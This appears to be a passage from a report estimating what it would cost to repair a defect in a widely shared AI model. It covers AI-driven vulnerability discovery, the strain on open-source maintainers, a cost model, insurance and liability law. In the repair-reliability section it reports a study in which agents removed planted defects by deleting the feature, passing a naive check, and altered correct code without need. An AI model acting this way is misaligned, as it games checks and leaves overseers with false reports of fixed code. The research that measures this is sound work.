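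### Did more discoveries slow down repair?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the most careful study of the programme. It compares 13 Glasswing firms, the launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models before the programme began. After the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or by about 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even faster.

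The size of the rise depends on the comparison. It was about 40% relative to 26 large firms from outside China. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it excludes the months when the Glasswing firms disclosed the most.

Mosk then checked whether the extra discoveries had slowed repairs, using two measures. The first is the time between a software maker receiving a report of a flaw and releasing a fix. It covers 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to companies. Before they had access to Mythos, the Glasswing firms typically took about 109 days. Afterwards they became roughly 28% faster relative to other companies. The improvement could be due to chance, but a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely.

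The second measure is the time from the publication of a flaw to its fix in a Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, which packages other people's programs and delivers updates to users. The distributions' security teams had no access to Mythos, so they had more flaws to deal with and no new help. Their median time to a fix was one day both before and after the launch. Before the launch, they fixed 83% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within 90 days. That share may have fallen slightly after the launch, but probably by no more than 11 percentage points.

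These results are the best evidence that people can keep up when AI finds more flaws, but both measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so they exclude reports still waiting in a queue. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. The two figures cover different sets of organisations, but the gap is large enough that many flaws were probably still unrepaired. Mosk accepts that a shortage of people to fix them may be the reason.

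The study also cannot show whether users installed the fixes, and many users of Log4j were slow to do so.

### Too many good reports

The Glasswing firms are some of the world's richest software companies, but volunteers maintain much open-source software, and many of them say they are overloaded. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in May that security reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, more than one a day, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) reports that halfway through one release cycle, the project had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used projects, supported this account in etn.se's *New problem*.

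A maintainer can reject an obviously wrong report in a minute, but has to work through a long, detailed one to find out whether it is right. According to Cornelißen, Stenberg's team spent hours in May on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and found only one vulnerability, of low severity. By November, Stenberg had assessed most of a batch of 34 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

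Projects have started to limit the attention they give to security reports. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) describes how curl stopped accepting them from 1 July to 3 August. Since late October, it has handled low- and medium-severity reports only in public and reserved its private process for dangerous flaws. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic has the same shortage. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Projects that sign up for the new service, OSS Scanner, receive reports that no person has reviewed. Maintainers get warnings sooner but must verify them themselves, so the total work of verification stays the same. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends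 the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers repair theirs. In the first three weeks of another Anthropic product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to code ownership, since its customers did not have to go through volunteers or agree on a disclosure date. A deployer repairing its own integrations would be in a similar position, but nobody has published how many of the customers' patches worked.

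Ordinary software development shows a similar pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Mosk cites the same research as evidence that the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, because the later steps still depend on people.

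### How reliable are the repairs?

AI can find and repair some flaws without human help. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, that forbade human intervention. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they knew what a good patch had to achieve, which a company repairing its own products often doesn't know.

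A repair can also create a new flaw. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write small Python programs in response to 26 prompts. Two conventional scanners checked the code for security weaknesses, a model repaired it, and the scanners checked it again. Over 80 runs, the repairs reduced the average number of findings per program from 1.34 to 0.78. When the model also received the scanners' findings, the average fell to 0.58.

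However, 15% to 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and the method, introduced at least one new kind of finding. With the better method, repairs added about 0.27 new findings per program, so nearly half of the weaknesses left after repair were new. The results may also overstate how well that method works, because the same scanners were used to list the problems and to evaluate the repairs. The scanners cannot find every weakness, and they did not check whether the programs still worked.

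An agent may even remove a defect by deleting the feature that contains it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of them broke a project's own rules, such as which part of the program may use which other part. Three Claude models tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with an outside checker that told them where the problem was and what a repair should achieve. A repair counted only if the code still compiled and kept its feature:

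| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker | Feature removed when alone | Cost per change, alone and with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 10% | $0.18, $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 25% | $0.06, $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 35% | $0.91, $1.73 |

With the checker, the medium model repaired twice as many changes as the large one alone, at about a fifth of the cost. A test that checked only whether the defect was gone would have scored Fable 5.1 at 80% when it worked alone, because it would have counted the deletions as repairs. When the models reviewed five correct changes without the checker, Sonnet 5.5 still altered the code every time, and Fable 5.1 deleted the feature in a fifth of its runs.

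Wynter's company sells the checker, and the experiment favors it: the checker could detect all 31 defects, while nine free tools together detected eight. The models working alone had to discover rules that were already built into the checker. When a defect was visible in the code, they repaired it almost every time without help. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can repair a flaw once somebody has described and located it, as a deployer will have done after a careful inventory.

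An incomplete inventory of the code that needs fixing can make an agent perform worse. In one change, four lines needed the same correction, but the checker reported only one. Haiku 4.5 corrected all four in every run without the checker, but corrected only the reported line in four of five runs with it.

### What cheap repairs would save

An attempt at a repair cost between six cents and $1.73 in Wynter's study, so the price of computing is hardly an obstacle. But cheap repairs lower the total only as far as repair was a large part of it. If repair makes up a share *r* of the original cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, while everything else stays the same, the new cost as a share of the old one is

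*r*/*k* + (1 − *r*)

If repair and verification each account for half the cost of a fix, making repair ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45% (0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original cost). Even free repair would cut it by only 50%. The saving would have been smaller in the year 2000 work, where searching and testing made up most of the bill. If corrections were a fifth of that bill, making them ten times cheaper would have saved 18%.

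For the hypothetical insurance firm, repairing one tool would cost $300 instead of $3,000, but verifying the repair would still cost $2,000. Repairing and verifying all ten affected tools would cost $23,000 instead of $50,000. The engineers would finish in a little over four weeks instead of seven, which would save nearly $11,000 on reading policies by hand. The total would fall 29%, from $130,000 to about $92,000.

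This assumes that every repair works. If only a share *s* of the agent's repairs pass verification, and the firm tries again after each failure, the average cost per tool is $2,300/*s*. An engineer who always succeeds costs $5,000 per tool, so the agent is cheaper only if more than 46% of its repairs pass. The two larger models in Wynter's study were almost exactly at that level when they worked alone, and far above it with the checker. Good instructions could therefore matter more to the firm than a better model.

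The saving would be much larger if AI also made verification cheap, as it already does for some flaws. Mosk distinguishes flaws that a machine can confirm, for example because a particular input crashes the program, from those that can't be confirmed without understanding what the software is supposed to do. An agent can cheaply test its repair of the first kind of flaw thousands of times. A missing exclusion in a policy summary is the second kind, because it doesn't crash a program.

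### Checking a repair with a related model

The firm could use another AI model to check whether each summary is complete. If that model comes from the same family as the flawed one, it may overlook the same omissions, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. The agent that writes the repair could have the flaw too. If the provider switches the flawed model off, any agent that runs on it also stops, so the firm can't use that agent for the repairs.

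Ghanem proposes a way to measure how far a checker shares the weaknesses of the model it checks:

*ρ* = (share of the model's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted errors that it misses)

A value of 1 means that the checker is no worse at catching this model's errors than at catching errors from other sources. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 repairs, of which 200 are faulty, and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. The checker will miss 20 of the faulty repairs if *ρ* is 1 and 60 if *ρ* is 3, even though its score on the planted errors is the same in both cases. A deployer can estimate *ρ* only by having people examine a sample of the agent's repairs without the checker's help.

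Ghanem presents this effect as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it across the writing, defence and testing of the same software. Choosing a checker from another provider helps only partly. Conventional scanners, compilers and mathematical proofs are less prone to shared mistakes, but only for the kinds of fault they can detect. They also don't show whether the deployer asked for the right thing.

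A person can judge that, but their check is independent only if they examine the repair before seeing the model's verdict. Someone who reads the verdict first is more likely to miss what the model missed.

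## An estimate for a defect in a widely used model

The hypothetical insurance firm could count its 40 tools, but the number of integrations is uncertain for a model that companies all over the world share. The estimate below is an original calculation using the cost equation, C = S + N·i + N·q·(f + v) + L, with customer numbers from OpenAI and Anthropic, prices and timings from earlier repairs, and assumptions where figures are missing.

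### How many integrations there are

OpenAI's products reach 2.5 million businesses, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). OpenAI counts any organisation that pays for ChatGPT for Work or for its API, which lets other software call a model. The total therefore includes firms that have no integrations because their staff only chat with ChatGPT, as well as large banks that may have hundreds.

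Anthropic has fewer but larger customers. Panto's *Anthropic AI Statistics* (2026) gives more than 300,000 business customers, but it is a weak source because it is a page on a software vendor's blog. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus mentions 11,900 customers above $100,000.

The number of integrations per customer is harder to estimate. Anthropic (2026) reports that businesses starting with one use later add more. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes "deeper workflow integration" and a 320-fold rise in one measure of API use per organisation over one year. This suggests more integrations, or heavier use of existing ones, but doesn't show how many each customer has.

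If each of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers has 20 integrations, half as many as the insurance firm, and each of the others has one, the total is about 526,000. So 500,000 is a reasonable round estimate of the integrations affected by a defect common to Anthropic's models. If OpenAI's business customers average one integration each, the total is 2.5 million. This may be too high, because Panto (2026) puts the number of developers using OpenAI's platform at 4 million. If a typical integration takes three developers, they can have built only about 1.3 million.

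Another assumption is that an engineer costs $125 an hour, based on the insurance firm's rate of $1,000 a day. QSM used about $90 an hour in its 1997 simulation of year 2000 repairs, before almost three decades of inflation, so $125 is probably low for American engineers, though high for those in many other countries. The last assumption is that 10% of integrations are regulated, meaning that an outside body has to approve a change, as with a medical device or a classified network.

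### Three cases

In case A, the provider repairs a hosted model without disturbing the products built on it, and each deployer spends two hours checking. With 500,000 integrations and $100 an hour, this costs

500,000 × 2 × $100 = $100 million

In case B, the repair changes the model's behaviour enough that each integration needs 80 hours of repair and testing:

500,000 × 80 × $100 = $4 billion

In case C, the provider cannot repair the model and deployers have to replace it. This costs $150,000 for each regulated integration and $20,000 for each of the others:

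50,000 × $150,000 + 450,000 × $20,000 = $16.5 billion

The two prices in case C, $150,000 for a regulated integration and $20,000 for any other, are guesses. They equal 1,500 and 200 hours of work at $100 an hour. QSM's simulated company spent an amount between the two, about $100,000 per system, on its year 2000 repairs.

OpenAI's customer numbers and the higher hourly rate multiply every result by 6.25:

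| Case | Hours per integration | 500,000 integrations at $100 an hour | 2.5 million integrations at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check | 2 | $100 million | $625 million |
| B: repair and test | 80 | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| C: replace | 1,500 if regulated, otherwise 200 | $16.5 billion | $103 billion |

### Source repair, lost service and past outputs

The figures so far include only the deployers' own work. The estimate allows $10 million for the repair at the source, S, in cases A and B, where further training is enough, and $500 million in case C, where the provider trains a new model from scratch.

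Lost service and past outputs add to the cost only where the flaw does harm. The estimate assumes this is a quarter of integrations, the same share as at the insurance firm. Lost service cost that firm $400 a week per affected tool. The average wait for repair is one week in case A, eight weeks in case B and 15 in case C. Correcting past outputs costs $1,200 per affected integration, based on the same firm's figure. This is the same in all three cases because it depends on how long the flaw went unnoticed, not on the method of repair.

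With 2.5 million integrations, the costs in billions of dollars are:

| | A: check | B: repair and test | C: replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Deployers' work | 0.63 | 25.0 | 103.1 |
| Lost service | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Past outputs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.6 | 27.8 | 108.1 |

With 500,000 integrations and $100 an hour, the totals are $0.3 billion, $4.6 billion and $17.9 billion.

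In case A, correcting past outputs costs more than checking the repair. Even if the provider fixed its model perfectly overnight, its customers would still face costs of well over a billion dollars.

The lost-service line is the most likely to be far too low. It is based on every integration being an office tool that a person can replace for $400 a week, whereas the CrowdStrike outage cost at least $635 per machine, much of it within days. If the provider in case C switched the model off at once, all 2.5 million integrations would lose service instead of a quarter of them, and the line would rise to $15 billion. The estimate excludes injuries and lawsuits.

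### How long each case would take

| Case | Time | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| A: check | One day to three weeks | GPT-4o's rollback and the return of Fable 5 |
| B: repair and test | Three months to a year | Late moves away from retired models on GitHub |
| C: replace | Seven months to three years | Claude's removal from the Pentagon and the main period of year 2000 spending |

The range for case A covers the provider's repair. Some deployers will take much longer to check it, and some will never do so.

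For case B, just over half of the late moves that Kim found came within three months of the shutdown. If a similar share of the remaining projects moved every three months, 95% would have moved after about a year. This may be optimistic, given how slowly the last repairs went in vehicle recalls.

Case C would take at least the seven months the Pentagon needed, because the department could give orders to its staff and contractors. There may also be too few engineers for every deployer to move that fast. Replacing the model in 2.5 million integrations takes 825 million hours, or a year's work for about 460,000 people working 1,800 hours each. To finish in seven months, deployers would need nearly 800,000 engineers working on nothing else. If the work took three years, with an average wait of 18 months, lost service would rise from $3.8 billion to almost $20 billion.

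None of these ranges applies to copies of an open-weight model. Log4j is the better precedent for those, because its faulty copies may stay in use for a decade or longer.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the $27.8 billion in case B and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours per integration | 80 | 8 to 200 | $5.3 to $65.3 |
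| Number of integrations | 2.5 million | 300,000 to 5 million | $3.3 to $55.5 |
| Cost of an hour | $125 | $60 to $200 | $14.8 to $42.8 |
| Weekly lost service per affected integration | $400 | $100 to $4,000 | $26.3 to $45.8 |
| Share of integrations where the flaw does harm | 25% | 5% to 100% | $25.6 to $36.0 |
| Source repair | $10 million | $1 million to $500 million | $27.8 to $28.3 |

The estimate depends most on the hours per integration and the number of integrations, and both are poorly known. An average of 80 hours is probably too high, because most of the changes Kim found were small edits to applications that use only prompts. The average would also be eight hours if one integration in ten needed the full 80 and the rest needed none. AI agents could lower the hours further, although they save less time on testing than on repair.

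In case C, deployers' work would cost $83 billion if 5% of integrations were regulated and $144 billion if 20% were.

But the difference between the cases affects the total more than any single input does. Case B costs 17 times as much as case A because its repair also changes the model's other behaviour. If a provider could prevent those changes by spending an extra $500 million on the repair, the total would fall by more than $25 billion, and nearly all of that saving would go to its customers.

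### Why the total is smaller than for the year 2000 problem

Koskinen's figure of $200 billion for worldwide spending on the year 2000 problem was about 0.6% of world output in 1999, which was roughly $33 trillion. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the $108 billion in case C is 0.09% of it, about a seventh of the share spent on the year 2000 problem. The cost in case B is 0.02% of world output.

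Most of the gap comes from scope. The date fault affected organisations of every kind, while the estimate counts only one provider's customers. QSM's medium-sized company had 200 systems to repair, while the estimate is based on an average of one integration per OpenAI customer.

The gap could close quickly. OpenAI had twice as many business customers in August 2026 as a year earlier (OpenAI, 2026). If the number of integrations doubled every year and world output stayed constant, the cost in case C would reach 0.6% of output in a little under three years. The number of customers is unlikely to double for that long, but the number of integrations could if existing customers keep adding them.

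### Who would pay

In case B, the provider's repair makes up less than 0.1% of the total cost. Deployers bear the rest unless a contract, an insurance policy or a court ruling shifts some of it to someone else.

Contracts are unlikely to help customers. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility because their customers have few alternatives. Switching to a competitor is expensive, so threatening to leave gives customers little bargaining power. Delta has already faced a similar contractual limit on liability in its dispute with CrowdStrike.

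It may not even be clear who should compensate whom. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where one company's model transcribes doctors' notes and another's uses the records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription model worse at recognizing some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis predictions get worse, and several hospitals drop the product. Its maker loses the income even though its own model has not changed, and it may not know that the transcription company exists.

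Insurers are also becoming less likely to pay. General liability policies cover a business that injures people or damages their property. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for such harm when it arises from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, quotes the exclusion's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition would include nearly every integration in the estimate.

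Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusion. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are also spreading to professional liability policies, and that most business customers have not checked their cover. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

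Even without exclusions, a deployer might struggle to find the right policy. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describe four kinds of AI loss that involve different policies. Two of them are defective output that harms an outsider and an outage at an important AI provider. A flawed model could cause both, first by giving bad answers and then by going offline for repair. A general liability policy would not normally cover the largest item in the estimate, the wages of the deployer's own engineers.

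The gap in cover may be temporary. Fenwick compares it with insurers' treatment of cyberattacks, which they first excluded from general policies and then covered in separate ones. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help a market for AI insurance develop. But a shared flaw is difficult for any insurer to cover, because thousands of customers may claim at once. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

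### What product liability law could change

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Whether it applies to AI models in the United States is unsettled, because courts have traditionally distinguished products from services and physical objects from information. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

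Sharkey draws on existing rules for components. A company that supplies a defective part can be liable even if another company built the finished product, and a manufacturer that learns of a substantial risk after the sale may have to warn people about it. The Supreme Court has held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn even though others had added the asbestos parts that made workers ill. By analogy, a model provider could not ignore a flaw merely because it appeared after a customer had fine-tuned the model.

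The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a 2026 model bill from an advocacy group, would write much of this into state law. It classifies advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt-writing would not count as substantial alterations. Liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, which could then recover a share from the others. The bill would also void contract clauses that make a deployer cover the developer's liability.

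The institute justifies this by saying that developers routinely shift liability to their customers. The institute is campaigning for the law, but its claim fits what Hopkins and colleagues describe.

The bill would help injured people more than it would help deployers with large repair costs. Sharkey notes that product liability typically concerns physical injury or property damage. A company that spends 80 hours retesting a chatbot has suffered neither, so deployers would probably still bear the $25 billion cost of their work in case B.

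### How the allocation of costs affects speed

A provider that pays only for S has little financial reason to choose the repair that requires the least work from its customers. With 2.5 million integrations, a more careful repair that cut deployers' work from 80 hours to 40 per integration would save them $12.5 billion. The provider might still reject that repair if it delayed its next model by a month. Its main reason to choose it is the risk of losing customers, and high switching costs reduce that risk.

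Deployers can have a similar reason to delay if they pay for their own repairs but not for the harm their products do to others. The model bill would put pressure on both sides by requiring courts to consider, when deciding whether a model is defective, whether the companies involved had processes for investigating reports promptly and for updating or withdrawing the model.

Liability could also delay the first step, admitting the flaw. A provider that announces a defect gives injured people evidence to use in court, so its lawyers may want to wait until the cause is certain. A duty to warn makes waiting risky too, but only if someone can later show when the provider knew about the defect. The bill therefore requires developers to keep test results, incident reports and other records for at least six years, and lets courts draw conclusions against those that fail to produce them.

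Hopkins and colleagues also expect market structure to matter. A company that owns every part of a product can test and deliver a repair without negotiating with anyone, but it can also hide the flaw or blame the customer. Where many independent companies compete, a hospital can drop a bad sepsis model more easily. But if the replacement depends on the same faulty transcriptions, switching won't fix the problem, and the companies may lose weeks working out who is at fault.

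The most direct remedy would be to make the provider pay for the whole repair, as carmakers must, which would give it a strong reason to minimize the deployers' work. But the deployers' work in case B costs $25 billion, slightly more than a year of OpenAI's revenue at the $2 billion a month that Panto reports. A company facing claims of that size can go bankrupt, as Takata did, and leave them partly unpaid. Requiring the provider to pay part of the deployers' costs, up to a fixed limit, might speed up repairs more than giving deployers a right to full compensation that the provider cannot afford.

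### Are the figures too uncertain to use?

The totals run from $0.3 billion to $108 billion, a range so wide that it is arguably no better than admitting ignorance. Several inputs come from a hypothetical firm. The inputs may also be wrong in the same direction, and the table does not show the effect of this because it changes only one input at a time. Similar outside forecasts of the cost of fixing the year 2000 problem were much too high.

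The objection is right for anyone budgeting for a global repair, but many practical decisions do not depend on the total. Suppose a deployer can maintain good regression tests for $500 a year per integration, and the tests would save 40 hours of work at $125 an hour, or $5,000, if something like case B happened. The tests pay for themselves if the chance of such an event is above 10% a year. At $100 an hour, the threshold rises to 12.5%. The number of integrations in the world, one of the least certain inputs, does not affect this result.

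The hours saved do affect the result. If the tests saved only ten hours, the chance would have to be above 40% a year, and few deployers would think it that high. A deployer can measure the hours saved by timing its next routine change of model, which it will probably have to make within a year or so. OpenAI and Anthropic could improve the other weak input, because they can see from their records how many customer applications call each model.
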